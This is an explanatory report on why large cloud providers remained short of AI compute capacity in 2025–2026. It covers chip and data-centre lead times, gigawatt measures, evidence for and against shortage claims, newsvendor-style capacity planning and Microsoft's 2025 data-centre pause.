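# Data centre supply chains and compute capacity as limits on AI at large cloud providers

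## What compute capacity is and how it is built

Large cloud providers rent out compute capacity worldwide from data centres they own or lease. The main ones are Amazon, through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, through Azure, Google and Oracle. Compute capacity is computing equipment that is installed in a data centre, has electricity and can run work. In 2026 the providers could not meet customers' demand for it, although they are among the richest companies in the world and were spending at a record rate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers (capital expenditure) in the third quarter alone. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

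Spending did not close the gap between supply and demand. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in late October that demand still exceeded supply. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent Alphabet, had called the company "compute constrained" in the spring, according to NBR's *AI hyperscalers’ architecture of scarcity*. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in July that even $220 billion of spending would not meet demand in 2026, and that he expected the same in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*).

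Executives gain from describing demand as strong, so their statements alone do not establish how large the gap is. Microsoft's spending is stronger evidence. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter, $45.2 billion, was below analysts' forecasts, which Hood attributed partly to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Fitzgerald gives the same reason for a $5 billion cut in Microsoft's planned spending for the year. Microsoft had the money but too little finished capacity to spend it on. A working data centre needs chips, memory, electricity and a building at the same time, and each has its own lead time, the wait between ordering an input and being able to use it. Spending more shortens these waits only somewhat.

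### Who uses the capacity, and for what

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). Synergy Research Group estimated that AWS had about 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, as reported in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026). Oracle is smaller but belongs in the group because of its role in AI. Its Stargate venture with the AI developer OpenAI and the investor SoftBank was building a data centre of about a gigawatt in Abilene, Texas (S&P Global, 2025).

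Three kinds of user draw on this capacity. The first is ordinary outside customers, the companies and public bodies that rent servers for websites, databases and, increasingly, AI. The second is the providers' own products. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, has more than 30 million paid seats and runs on equipment that Azure's customers also want. The third is AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which buy capacity in very large blocks. According to Jassy's 2026 letter to Amazon shareholders, OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion to AWS.

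Outsiders can't easily tell how much capacity each group takes. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year came from customers other than the leading model developers. But that revenue includes office software, which needs few AI chips per dollar, so the developers' share of the AI equipment is probably well above a tenth. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed clouds that show a few quarters of growth by selling to "four customers who buy a lot of capacity" (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), though Microsoft is itself one of OpenAI's main hosts. The three groups compete for the same machines, and S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) found that demand from customers and demand from the providers' own services both exceeded supply.

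Compute capacity is used for training and inference. Training builds a model by running one job across thousands of chips, often for weeks, to adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer users' requests, for as long as people use it. The computing needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data centres draw power, reports that messages to ChatGPT rose from 451 million a day in June 2024 to 2,627 million a day a year later. S&P Global's analysts expect inference eventually to earn cloud providers more than training.

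A training job can run wherever there is enough power, but customers often want inference close to their other applications and data because distance adds delay. Amazon's letter gives this closeness as one reason customers choose AWS. A gigawatt of capacity in a remote place may therefore relieve a shortage for training more than it does for inference.

### From chip design to a running server

Two lines of work have to meet before any capacity exists. One makes the hardware and the other makes the place where it runs.

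The hardware supply chain begins with the design of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia and AMD design them, as do the cloud providers themselves. Google's is the TPU, Amazon's is Trainium and Microsoft's is Maia. A contract manufacturer, most often TSMC of Taiwan, then fabricates the chips. The processor would sit idle much of the time without fast access to data, so memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one module.

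A server manufacturer then mounts the modules on boards with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, and builds them into racks. Wiwynn, one such manufacturer, makes custom hardware for Amazon's data centres in Texas, at a plant whose expansion Amazon (2026) announced in September.

To build a data centre, a developer first finds a site with land, water and a prospect of getting electricity. It then applies for a connection to the grid operator, which studies the request, agrees terms and builds the lines and transformers the new load needs. Some developers build their own power plant instead. Meanwhile, builders construct the powered shell, a finished building with electricity and cooling, ready for servers.

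The two lines meet at installation and testing. Technicians move racks from the loading dock to the floor, connect power, cooling and network, and check that everything works together. The site's electrical behaviour also needs testing, because AI chips can raise and lower their power draw rapidly and in unison. Song and colleagues note that unexpected results in the grid tests can delay the start of operations. The table gives one recent lead time for each step, or the closest available figure from a company or researcher.

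| Step | Lead time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About 18 months | Time left until broad availability of Trainium4, a design already under way at the date of Amazon's letter |
| Fabrication, advanced packaging, memory, server assembly | 6–24 months | Amazon's range from paying for a component to billing a customer, with no split by step |
| Site | 2.5 years in Dallas, 7 in Virginia | From planning to grid connection, so power and building fall inside it (Song and colleagues) |
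| Power | 5–10 years | Typical time for the grid operator's side of the work (Song and colleagues) |
| Building | 18–36 months | Typical construction time (Song and colleagues) |
| Installation and testing | No duration given; down by nearly 50% in a year | Dock to live operation for new GPUs in the largest regions of Microsoft |

These numbers vary in quality, and the hardware row is the weakest. Amazon's range starts at payment, which may come well after the order, and it doesn't show which of the four steps is slowest. The same range nominally covers land, power and buildings too. It is shorter than the five to ten years given for grid work because the two periods start at different points, and a developer can wait in a grid queue for years before paying for much. The grid figure is also a broad generalisation, since getting from planning to connection takes two and a half years in Dallas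 but ten in Tokyo and Amsterdam.

The rows do not add up to a total because the hardware and the site are prepared at the same time. The slower of the two determines how long the whole project takes, and in most places that is the site. Suppose a provider orders accelerators on the day it starts planning a site in Virginia. The chips arrive within about two years, but the site opens in seven. Amazon puts the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years, so the hardware would be near the end of that life on opening day. Providers therefore order the hardware late, and Hood described processors of all kinds as having relatively short lead times.

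In a shortage, even small improvements in installation, the last step, are valuable. Microsoft said in July that faster installation and better use of its existing machines had pushed Azure's growth above its own forecast, because customers bought the extra capacity within the quarter. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that by October Amazon was installing one AI chip about every 14 seconds, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as quickly. At that pace, Amazon would install roughly 2.25 million chips in a year.

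### What a gigawatt measures

Providers mostly state capacity in gigawatts of electric power. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 and expects to double its total by the end of 2027. Microsoft added one gigawatt between April and June 2026. Power is a practical unit because chip counts are hard to compare, since chips change every year or two and differ between makers. The power a site can draw stays fixed for years and limits the equipment that can run there. Utilities, builders and landlords also already specify power in their contracts.

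A gigawatt of data centre capacity may be contracted, built or powered. Contracted capacity may be only an agreement and an undeveloped site. According to Song and colleagues, Virginia had 11,300 megawatts of data centre capacity operating and another 37,500 in planning; Dallas had 1,800 operating and 10,000 planned. Some requests for grid connections are speculative, so part of the planned capacity will never be built. Built capacity has a finished building but may have no electricity, because transformers and power lines often take longer to complete than the data centre, and some finished buildings are waiting for them. Powered capacity has electricity but may still lack servers.

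AI-equipped capacity is the part of a provider's capacity that holds working accelerators. It is smaller than any provider's total because ordinary servers use power too. The rest is also in demand. Jassy wrote in his letter that two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and that Amazon refused because other customers needed it.

A site's capacity in gigawatts also depends on where the power is measured. Cooling and electrical losses take up some of the power that comes in from the grid. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness, the power a whole facility draws divided by the power its computing equipment uses. At a ratio of 1.25, a site that draws 1 gigawatt has 800 megawatts for computing. Two companies can therefore both announce "1 gigawatt" when one means the power for the whole site and the other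 means the power for computing alone, which at this ratio gives the second company a quarter more power for computing.

Even a careful figure for powered, AI-equipped capacity doesn't measure how much computing that capacity produces. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) points out that power usage effectiveness can't be converted into operations per watt, because it describes the building rather than the chips. Output also depends on software. Microsoft said it had quadrupled the amount of Copilot work its systems could process since the start of 2026 by tuning chips, systems and software, a gain that wouldn't appear in a count of gigawatts.

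### The binding constraint

An accelerator without power does nothing, and neither does power without an accelerator. Capacity in service therefore follows the input in shortest supply, the binding constraint, and more of any other input adds nothing. For one site, leaving aside everything except chips and power:

accelerators running = the smaller of (accelerators delivered) and (power for computing ÷ power per accelerator)

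Suppose a hypothetical site draws 1 gigawatt. At the ratio of 1.25 given above, 800 megawatts of that is available for computing. If each accelerator needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server around it, the site can run 400,000 accelerators. If only 300,000 arrive, they use 600 megawatts and leave 200 megawatts idle. Another 100,000 accelerators would then raise the site's computing output by a third, while a second power line would not raise it at all. If 500,000 arrive, 100,000 stay in storage for lack of power, and further chips would not raise output.

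Storing an accelerator for a year can waste a fifth or a sixth of its useful life. Leaving a data centre partly empty for a year wastes a much smaller share of the building's life, which Amazon expects to be 30 years or more.

The same rule applies to the production of each input. An accelerator maker can ship modules only until it runs out of processors, memory stacks or packaging slots. In autumn 2026, Intel said that shortages of packaging, memory and other components had held its shipments below demand, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

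The limit also applies site by site, so a provider can be short of capacity even when all its company-wide totals look sufficient. If a provider had two copies of the invented site, each with power for 400,000 accelerators, and sent 300,000 accelerators to one and 500,000 to the other, it would have enough power in total for all 800,000, but only 700,000 could run. Moving the surplus 100,000 to the other site would fix this if that site had room and suitable cooling.

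A site can do somewhat more computing within the same power limit. If better cooling reduced the ratio from 1.25 to 1.15, the same grid connection would support about 435,000 accelerators, and more efficient chips would do more work with the same 800 megawatts. Such changes help most when power is the limiting factor and do little for a site that is waiting for chips.

The input that limits capacity also changes over time. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review by a vendor of company-filings data, found that 30 of 42 companies along the chain disclosed some constraint on supply or capacity. It concluded that memory was the limit in 2026 and that electricity would be from 2027. The count shows how widespread the shortages are but not which is most limiting, so the forecast is the vendor's own judgement. If the forecast is right, new orders for grid connections can do little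 to ease the 2027 shortage in the slower regions. A Virginia site that takes seven years from planning to connection and opens in 2027 would have entered planning in 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

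## How to tell whether a provider is short of capacity

A provider is short of capacity when customers want to rent more at today's price than it can run. Outsiders can't observe either side of that comparison directly. Providers rarely publish their waiting lists, and the lists would be unreliable anyway, since a customer who expects a refusal may ask several providers for the same machines or not ask at all. Testing a claim of shortage means working through indirect evidence, roughly in this order:

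1. Read the risk factors in the annual report and compare them with earlier years.
2. Line up executives' dated statements about the shortage and check which forecasts came true.
3. Find a quarter in which capacity arrived earlier or later than planned, and look at what revenue did.
4. Check rental prices for accelerators, especially older models.
5. Compare the equipment the company bought with the power it brought into service.
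6. Ask who would still want the capacity at a higher price.

### Risk factors in annual reports

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, a disclosure rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, requires listed companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment in them speculative or risky. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must explain how each risk affects it in particular, but doesn't have to estimate how likely the risk is, what it would cost or when it might occur.

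Microsoft's annual report for 2022 did not mention graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator, but the report it filed in July 2023 added them to a risk factor about outages. They appear in a list of things its data centres depend on, which also includes land with building permits, predictable energy and networking supplies. Amazon warns in its recent reports that it relies on a limited group of suppliers for semiconductors, including GPUs. Alphabet says that it has experienced or may experience shortages and longer lead times.

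The 2023 change shows when Microsoft decided that GPU supply mattered to investors, about eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The warning's presence in later years is much less informative. Lawyers have little reason to remove a warning once it is in, so the same sentence can remain both during a severe shortage and when supply is adequate.

A change from "may" to "has" in a provider's risk disclosures deserves more attention than the list of inputs. Companies can be sued for blurring the two. In 2021 a US federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for presenting a security problem as a hypothetical risk after it had learned of an actual one. Alphabet's wording on supply shortages, "has or may", avoids this problem because it covers both cases, but that also makes it nearly useless as evidence of a current shortage.

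US law protects forecasts from many investor lawsuits if the company attaches adequate warnings, and Microsoft opens its earnings calls with such warnings. The protection doesn't cover statements about the present. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, therefore takes more legal risk when she says that demand exceeds supply today than when she predicts the end of the shortage. But she has never put a number on the gap, so her statement could describe a small shortage or a large one.

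### Forecasts that the shortage would end

Microsoft has given several dates for when its capacity shortage would ease, and has missed every one that has passed. On the October 2024 call, Nadella expected some of the supply and demand to match up in the first half of 2025 (Microsoft, 2024). In July 2025, Hood said that in January she had expected a better balance by June, and that she now hoped for December. By October, executives expected no change until after June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company. On its April 2026 call, Microsoft expected to remain short "at least through 2026" (Microsoft, 2026). Hood gave no estimate in July (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), and her October remark about demand did not include a date either.

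The table sets these statements beside those of Amazon and Google.

| Date | Company | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Microsoft | Some supply and demand to match up in the first half of 2025 |
| January 2025 | Microsoft | AI capacity roughly in line with near-term demand by June 2025 |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Chips, power and server parts all short; relief from the second half of 2025 |
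| April 2025 | Microsoft | Some AI shortage beyond June 2025 |
| July 2025 | Microsoft | Short through December 2025 |
| July 2025 | Amazon | Power the biggest single constraint, ahead of chips |
| October 2025 | Microsoft | Short until after June 2026 |
| October 2025 | Amazon | Power perhaps the industry's bottleneck, with chips possibly next |
| October 2025 | Google | Supply tight through 2026 |
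| April 2026 | Microsoft | Short at least through 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Google | "Compute constrained" |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Demand exceeds supply; no end date |
| July 2026 | Amazon | Demand to exceed supply in 2026 and in 2027 |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Demand exceeds supply; no end date |

In the 15 months from January 2025 to April 2026, the date by which Microsoft expected its shortage to ease moved back by at least 18 months. The January 2025 forecast concerned only AI capacity, but by April 2026 Hood was talking about shortages of ordinary processors and storage too. In October 2024 Nadella cited other companies' late delivery of leased capacity as one cause, and Hood cited it again two years later.

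Microsoft kept building even as it missed its dates. It added a gigawatt in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and remained short of capacity, so if the claim of a shortage is true, demand must have grown at least as fast as supply. The misses count slightly in favour of the claim, because a company that only wanted to advertise its popularity had no need to name dates, and each miss was awkward to explain. For capacity planning, a provider's date is best treated as the earliest possible one.

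Amazon's statements are harder to test because Andy Jassy changed the input he blamed. The binding constraint may have moved, or the company may have been making excuses. One can distinguish these by checking whether the input was also scarce for buyers with no stake in the cloud business. Memory was scarce for such buyers in 2026. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft's sales of Windows licences and devices fell 22%, and that Nadella blamed high PC prices caused by the cost of memory and storage. Microsoft had no reason to invent a problem that was hurting its own Windows business.

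In his 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that customers had already reserved a significant share of Trainium4, which will not be broadly available until about late 2027. This is good evidence that a new customer will struggle to get those chips. It is weaker evidence of how much computing people will do in 2027, because customers reserve chips before using them and have reason to reserve more than they need if they fear a shortage.

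Google has been the most consistent of the three. Its finance chief expected supply to stay tight through 2026, and Pichai's remark in the spring fits that forecast. Neither executive gave an end date that anyone can check yet.

### Signals in the accounts and the market

**Growth when capacity arrives.** A provider with unsold machines gains nothing from receiving a few more, so a change in growth when capacity arrives early or late suggests that the provider is short of it. In the first quarter of 2026 Azure grew 40%, faster than Microsoft had forecast, and on the April call Microsoft attributed this to capacity that came into service earlier in the quarter. In April its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin opened six weeks ahead of schedule. Azure then grew 43% in the second quarter, against a forecast of 39–40%. Faster installation explains part of that, as Microsoft said on the July call,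 and GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, explains another part. Microsoft began charging for Copilot according to use in June, and customers spent more on it than the company had expected.

The third quarter is harder to interpret. Leased capacity came late, which should have slowed Azure's growth if capacity was the limit, but Azure grew 48%, above the forecast of about 45%. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call, attributes the strength of Foundry, Azure's platform for building AI applications, to more efficient use of GPUs, higher revenue per token (the unit of text that a model processes) and extra capacity that Microsoft allocated to customers.

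Two of the three require no new machines. Microsoft divides incoming equipment between Azure's customers, its own applications, research and the replacement of old servers, so Azure can grow faster because another use gets less. It is fair to argue that the October result shows a shortage with some slack. The test is therefore most reliable when the provider also discloses how it divided the capacity, and least reliable when it changed its prices in the same quarter. New capacity that sits unsold, or sells only after a price cut, would be evidence against a shortage.

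A provider's backlog, the revenue it has contracted but not yet earned, is not a direct measure of unmet demand. Microsoft's backlog was $627 billion in March 2026, $678 billion in June and, according to its official results, *FY27 Q1*, $677 billion in September. It stopped growing in the same quarter that Azure's growth accelerated to 48%, because Microsoft signed new contracts about as fast as it earned revenue from old ones.

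The total can overstate demand for computing, since it includes office software and, through OpenAI, a large commitment from a single customer. Only about 30% of it falls due within a year. It can also include payments for machines that nobody uses. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, however much it uses, an average of nearly $7 billion a year.

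Backlog can also understate demand. Hood said in April that when customers pay by use, Microsoft may bill them without a contract first appearing in its bookings. As more products move to that model, backlog will capture less of the demand. The growth rate of new bookings is no more reliable. Bookings fell 12% in the third quarter, mostly because the same quarter of 2025 included unusually large Azure commitments.

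**Rental prices.** When analysts asked in July whether the shortage continued, Hood pointed to prices in the spot market, where customers rent accelerators at short notice without a long contract. Spot prices have an advantage over executives' statements because they show what customers actually paid. Prices for older chips are the most useful to watch. They normally fall as better chips appear, so a rise suggests that customers can't get enough chips of any kind.

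But large customers hold long contracts, and the spot price covers only the remaining capacity, so a modest change in supply can move it a long way. Rents can also rise without any change in demand if providers pass on higher equipment costs. In April Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its planned $190 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 to higher component prices. Advertised prices are poorer evidence than completed rentals, and a figure for one chip in one country may not apply to other chips or countries.

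A refusal like Amazon's over its Graviton processors is persuasive evidence of a shortage because the seller gives up revenue, but it matters what the buyer offered. Millward reported that Nadella said in October that Microsoft would take large orders "as long as the pricing is right" and would otherwise be patient. A provider that refuses a low bid is bargaining. A provider may also refuse a large order to limit its exposure to a single customer. A buyer that approaches several clouds also inflates the number of refusals. If a developer needs 100,000 accelerators and asks three providers, the three together can report demand for 300,000.

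**Unfinished construction.** Accountants record spending on assets not yet in use as construction in progress, and depreciate the assets only once they enter service. Amazon reports this balance in the notes to its accounts. If it rises faster than the value of property in use, more of the company's spending is tied up in assets it can't use yet, which may be held up by a missing transformer or permit. But the balance also rises when a company starts more projects, even if they are on time, and it combines half-built halls and crated servers in one figure. It may also leave out buildings that a landlord is still constructing for the provider. The balance is most useful when tracked over several years as a ratio to property in use.

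Capital expenditure needs similar care. Microsoft's plan for 2026 fell from about $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July entirely because of an accounting change. Microsoft had extended the estimated life of its buildings from 15 to 25 years, which moves many future data centre leases into a category that capital expenditure excludes. The later cut to $170 billion reflected late deliveries. According to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, the same delays held down spending in the third quarter, for which Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion, a figure that already included the accounting change.

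### The dispute over uninstalled chips

Ed Zitron, a longtime critic of the AI boom, argues that large numbers of GPUs are sitting in warehouses. If he is right, it seems odd to call accelerators scarce. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave support to part of Zitron's argument in late 2025, when he said on a podcast that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. Microsoft had paused some of its construction earlier that year.

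Both men can be right about the chips, because a company that says it is short of capacity could have idle accelerators for at least three reasons.

In the first case, which is the one Nadella describes, a shortage of powered shells (buildings with electricity connected) limits capacity. The provider has customers waiting and chips it can't install because the buildings are late.

The second is ordinary transit. Any company that installs equipment at a high rate has a lot of it on the way. At the pace Amazon had reached by October, each month between delivery and installation means roughly 190,000 chips in storage. A full warehouse therefore doesn't prove there is a problem, and the more useful measure is how long each chip stays there. Microsoft's installation times kept falling in the third quarter, by about another 20% for one recent Nvidia system, but its figures would not include any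 time that chips spent in a separate warehouse before they reached the data centre's dock.

The third reading, which would prove the sceptics right, is that the company bought too many chips for current demand. It makes different predictions: powered racks would stand empty, early capacity would bring in little revenue, and rents would fall. Microsoft's results for 2026 are evidence against the second prediction, and Hood's remark about spot prices is evidence against the third, although she gave no figures. Nobody outside the company can inspect the racks to check the first.

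A rough calculation can help show whether a stockpile of hardware is growing. In the second quarter of 2026, Microsoft spent about two thirds of its $41 billion of capital expenditure, or around $27 billion, on short-lived assets, mainly processors. It added a gigawatt of capacity in the same period. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt AI data centre holds about $35 billion of Nvidia equipment. On these numbers, Microsoft bought no more hardware than it could have installed.

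The estimate is crude because some of the new gigawatt may run ordinary servers, which cost less, and some may be leased space where another company owns the chips. In either case, the provider could still have a stockpile of chips. In the third quarter the short-lived share rose to about three quarters of $45.2 billion, or $34 billion, partly because memory and storage prices rose. A single comparison can mislead when chips arrive just before a building opens, so it is worth repeating each quarter.

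Chips that a cloud provider has bought but not installed should appear in its accounts as assets not yet in service. If a server manufacturer still holds the chips, they belong in that company's inventory. In both cases, Nvidia has already recorded the sale. Zitron's claim would be much stronger with figures for how many uninstalled chips cloud providers and server manufacturers each hold, and for how long.

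### Shortage at today's price

Suppose a provider can run 100 units of computing and charges $2 an hour for each. If customers want 130 units at that price, the provider is short by 30. If it raised the price to $3 and demand fell to 100, the shortage would end without new machines. Demand could also fall while the price stayed at $2. Suppose AI developers who pay with investors' money want 40 of the 130 units. If the investors stop funding them, demand falls to 90 and 10 units stand idle. The provider really was short of capacity before the funding stopped, but that shortage would have been a poor reason to build for the next 25 years.

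Some of the real demand depends on low prices. Only about 7% of Microsoft's business users had a paid Copilot seat by July 2026, and many customers were getting 20–40% off the list price, according to Directions on Microsoft. If Microsoft withdrew the discounts, Copilot would probably use less computing capacity.

GitHub Copilot offers a small test in the other direction. After it switched to usage-based charges in June, Microsoft reported that Copilot's revenue for the quarter was up more than 60% from the previous quarter and that business subscriptions were still growing, so the new charges did not drive customers away. But they applied for only the last month of that quarter, and higher revenue doesn't show whether people used more computing or just paid more for it.

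A planner would learn most from contract renewals. If customers renew at a higher price after seeing the results, and pay from their own earnings, that is good evidence of lasting demand. Few of the largest AI contracts are old enough to have come up for renewal. When an analyst asked Nadella in July about the danger of overbuilding, he said that everyone in the industry was reading a book about 1873, when a financial panic ended an American railway boom.

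## Deciding how much to build

A provider has to commit to a data centre years before it can know how much computing customers will want. Verdict's *Microsoft reassesses global data centre expansion* (2025) reports a Microsoft spokesperson saying that the company plans its capacity needs years in advance. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) announced a campus of about 2 gigawatts in Pecos, Texas, in which the company will invest over five to seven years. That is longer than the market for services like ChatGPT has existed, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

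A provider that builds too little capacity has to turn customers away, and one that builds too much pays for assets that earn nothing. These mistakes rarely cost the same amount, so a planner who builds to the middle of the forecast will usually build the wrong quantity.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Cu be the cost of having one unit too few and Co the cost of having one too many. The seller should keep adding units until:

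chance that demand is met = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

To see why, suppose the seller adds one more unit, and let p be the probability that the existing stock already covers demand. The extra unit goes unused with probability p, which costs Co, and prevents a lost sale with probability 1 − p, which saves Cu. It is worth adding as long as (1 − p) × Cu is greater than p × Co. The seller should stop when p reaches Cu ÷ (Cu + Co), where the two sides are equal.

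Suppose, using invented round numbers, that each missing gigawatt loses the provider $6 billion of profit a year, and an idle gigawatt of powered shells costs $0.5 billion a year. The provider should then build enough shells to cover demand in 6 ÷ (6 + 0.5), or 92%, of cases. An idle gigawatt full of chips costs far more, say $6 billion a year, so the target for equipped capacity is 6 ÷ (6 + 6), or 50%.

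The gap between the two idle costs is realistic. Jensen Huang estimates $35 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, which is almost $6 billion a year over six years. A $12.5 billion shell spread over 25 years costs $0.5 billion a year, before interest and upkeep. Even if interest and upkeep doubled the cost of an idle shell to $1 billion a year, the target would still be 86%.

If the planner thinks demand in three years is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 gigawatts, meeting the 92% target for shells and the 50% target for chips means planning 14.2 gigawatts of shells and 10 gigawatts of chips, a difference of 4.2 gigawatts from the same forecast.

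With late binding, the provider uses this gap by securing land, power and buildings early and ordering the expensive, short-lived chips later. In the example, if it ordered everything together, it would build 10 gigawatts and expect its mistakes to cost $15 billion a year, half from idle machines and half from lost sales. If it built 14.2 gigawatts of shells and bought chips only after it knew the demand, the expected cost would fall to about $2.3 billion. The real saving is smaller, because chips take months to arrive and demand can change in the meantime.

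The same reasoning applies to the stages before construction. If the right to enough land for a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 million a year, the target rises to 99%. A sensible provider therefore holds more land than power, more power than shells and more shells than chips. This helps explain why companies make speculative requests for grid connections. Each request is cheap for the company that makes it, but together the requests delay everyone in the queue.

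### Where the rule fails

Late binding assumes that chips will be available when the provider wants them. In a shortage they may not be, and an empty shell earns nothing even though customers are waiting. A provider that expects chips to be scarce has reason to order them earlier than the rule suggests.

The rule also needs a forecast with accurate probabilities, which are hard to judge when customers' demand is correlated. Suppose a provider has 100 customers who each want 0.1 gigawatts, give or take 0.05. If their needs vary independently, the highs and lows mostly cancel, and total demand is 10 gigawatts, give or take 0.5. If their needs all depend on the same belief about AI, they may cut back together, and the uncertainty is ten times larger, at 5 gigawatts. A planner who has seen only years of strong demand can easily mistake correlated demand for independent demand.

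If demand collapsed, the provider would also have trouble subletting its idle halls, because other companies would have empty halls too, and lenders would probably charge more. Each idle unit therefore costs more when many units are idle. The rule is based only on average gains and losses, which suits a company that can survive a bad outcome. A heavily indebted company should build less on the same forecast, since one bad year could bankrupt it.

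When providers compete for the same customer, building can be sensible for each of them but wasteful for the industry. Suppose an AI developer wants one gigawatt and three providers each have a one-in-three chance of winning the contract. At the costs above, a shell is worth building if the chance of using it is above about 8%, so all three build one and two shells stand idle. None of them would install chips before winning the contract, because a one-in-three chance is below the 50% needed to justify buying chips.

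Competition also changes the cost of having too little capacity. If extra supply pushes prices down and halves the profit on a gigawatt to $3 billion, the target for shells drops only to 86%, but the target for chips drops to 33%. But a customer turned away may sign with a rival and stay there for years. If that doubles the loss to $12 billion, the targets rise to 96% for shells and 67% for chips. A planner has to guess which effect will be stronger, and the guess matters much more for chips than for shells.

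The third difficulty is that chips age. A chip loses value more slowly than a newspaper but faster than a building, and newer models can make it less competitive even while it sits unused. On its July 2026 call, Microsoft said that its own Maia 200 chip gave 30% better performance per dollar than the latest hardware already in its data centres. Waiting can therefore get a buyer more computing for the same money. But memory prices rose sharply in 2026, so a buyer who waited could have paid more for the same machine. The one-period rule doesn't account for the choice of when to buy, so a planner has to compare ordering this year with ordering next year.

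### Microsoft's pause in 2025

Microsoft reserved data centre space more aggressively than most providers before it stopped. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, estimate that it took more than 60% of all newly leased, finished capacity between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024. By June 2024 it had leased more unopened space than the four other major providers combined (they count Meta among the four). It was also buying tens of thousands of acres for its own sites.

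In late 2024 Microsoft's CFO, Amy Hood, began to doubt the company's internal projections. She thought AI spending risked getting out of hand and slowed it down, according to people who worked with her and spoke to Bloomberg (*Microsoft CFO's AI Spending Runs Up Against Tech Bubble Fears*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire and had dropped several deals of about 100 megawatts each (Fortune, 2025). A month later they estimated that it had abandoned 2 gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe, according to Reuters' *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. In April Microsoft confirmed that it had paused a project in Licking County, Ohio, but still planned to spend more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the year to June (Fortune,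 2025). The Edge Malaysia's *Microsoft pulls back on data centres from Chicago to Jakarta* reported that the company had also pulled back on a campus near Jakarta and part of the site at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where it had spent $262 million on construction in the first six months.

The 2-gigawatt figure was probably the less important part of the pause, though it attracted most of the attention. Patel and colleagues say that it covered only non-binding letters of intent, and that Microsoft walked away from well over 2 gigawatts of them. Companies sign these letters because they cost little to drop. Microsoft kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases, due to start between 2025 and 2028, and Patel and colleagues expected the halt in leasing to affect supply only from 2027.

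The halt in Microsoft's own construction had earlier effects. By one estimate, it froze 1.5 gigawatts of capacity that had been due to open in 2025 and 2026. Many of these sites already had power and all the necessary permits, according to the same research. Microsoft stopped putting up building shells and delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

Accounts of the motive differ. TD Cowen thought that Microsoft had too much supply for its current forecast, mainly because it had decided not to support additional training work for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* also mentions disappointing results from Microsoft's own AI business. Fierce Network's *No, Microsoft isn't abandoning its data center growth plan* reports Nadella saying that the company was matching the location of its capacity and the type of work it could do to a worldwide customer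 base, and that he did not want "one big data center in one region". These explanations are reasonably compatible, since a giant campus for training OpenAI's models could be a poor place to serve customers who want inference near their own data.

They are better reasons for giving up a particular site than for freezing so many shells at once. At the illustrative costs above, keeping 1.5 gigawatts of empty shells would have cost $0.75 billion a year, and lacking them while customers waited would have cost $9 billion. Microsoft should therefore have stopped work on a shell only if it was more than 92% sure that the building would stand idle. It held back on buildings while it continued to buy processors, the reverse of late binding. In October 2025, as Millward reported, Hood said that for the past few years the company had been short of "the space or the power" for its processors rather than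 the processors themselves.

Many Microsoft executives later regretted the pause and considered it an important cause of the shortage, according to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft had to restrict new cloud subscriptions in some important regions of the United States and Europe, and lost some business to competitors. Rivals also took over some of the sites it had given up, according to the business newsletter ARPU.

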